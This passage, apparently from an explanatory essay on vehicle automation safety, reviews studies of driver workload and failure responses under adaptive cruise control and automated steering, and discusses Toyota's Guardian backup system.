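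According to slides from NASA, failures cause bigger problems when the degree of automation is higher, but transparency can reduce those problems. The simulator study by Wang, He and colleagues, in which displays showed drivers what the car had detected, supports this.

Norman thought the level of automation mattered as well as its design. He believed automation had reached an intermediate level of intelligence and should become either less intelligent or more so. In a later essay on automated cars, he summarised his paper as arguing that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because people would become complacent. This is close to Wiener and Curry's worry about reliability and compatible with the idea that protective automation is safe.

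### How much depends on which task the car takes over

Drivers' workload falls much further when the car steers as well as controlling its speed, as de Winter, Happee and colleagues found in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014), a review of mainly simulator studies. On a scale of 0 to 100, drivers' average workload rating was 44 in manual driving, 39 with ACC and 23 when both steering and speed were automated. Compared with manual driving, they completed 12 percent more tasks on a screen when using ACC and 161 percent more when both were automated. Some of the systems that automated both didn't require the driver to watch the road, so these figures probably overstate the effect of partial driving automation.

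The review also cites comparisons between ACC and automated steering on its own. In one simulator study, drivers completed 143 screen tasks with automated steering and 85 with ACC. In another, drivers used a DVD player 18 percent of the time with automated steering and 4 percent with ACC. These results support the idea that having to steer keeps drivers' eyes on the road. SAE classifies both systems as Level 1, so the effect on attention depends on which part of the driving the car takes over, not only on how much.

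Responses to failures varied even more. In one simulator study without a warning, 43 percent of drivers reacted too late to a hard-braking vehicle when the car controlled both steering and speed, compared with 22 percent with ACC. In another study with both automated, inattentive drivers avoided a stationary object when warned five or seven seconds ahead. So *m′* can be close to zero or very high for similar degrees of automation. This is good evidence that design matters, though these warnings depended on the car detecting the problem in time.

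These failure rates are far above the 3.3 percent in the invented example, but they don't show that supervised automation is dangerous, because the researchers staged difficult hazards that manual drivers might also miss. In a 1995 study cited in the review, 4 of 10 drivers with ACC hit a stationary queue that the system couldn't detect, and so did 1 of 10 manual drivers. The difference could be chance, but if these rates are accurate, ACC was worse because it missed every queue (*a* = 1). If it had handled 90 percent of them and its users had still hit 40 percent of the rest, the risk would have been 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent, compared with 10 percent in manual driving.

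De Winter and colleagues make the same argument in words: slow responses to critical events don't make automation unsafe if it reliably prevents those events. They also found that drivers can notice more with automation if they use their spare attention to watch the road. In a military convoy study, drivers told to look for objects spotted 47 percent of them with automation and 39 percent without it.

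In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Virginia Tech's contrasting results for borrowers and owners fit that description.

### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota's Guardian would back up the driver instead of making her a supervisor. Pratt (2019) explained in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* that as the driver approached the edge of a safe range of movement, Guardian would begin to nudge the car back, blending its inputs with hers. He compared this to a fighter jet, in which a computer translates the pilot's commands and keeps the aircraft within safe limits.

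Guardian would do much more than AEB. When a Toyota test vehicle recorded a three-car crash on a California motorway, engineers recreated it in a simulation and on a test track. They concluded that Guardian's best response would have been to accelerate out of the way. A system that can steer and accelerate might prevent crashes that braking can't, which would reduce *b*. But it could cause harm in more ways by acting on a false detection, which would increase *f*.

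The record of AEB, GPWS and train protection supports the principle behind Guardian, but it doesn't show that Guardian itself would work. The engineers used the recorded crash to develop Guardian, so its success in that scenario is weak evidence. The recreation also can't show how often Guardian would intervene unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

Pratt also wanted Guardian to back up self-driving systems. If the two systems failed independently, the risk would be *a* × *b*, ignoring false interventions and hazards that the self-driving system creates. But if they relied on the same faulty information, both could fail on the same hazard, as the Metro's automatic driving and train protection did at Fort Totten. Toyota planned to let other companies supply the self-driving system, which might make shared failures less likely.
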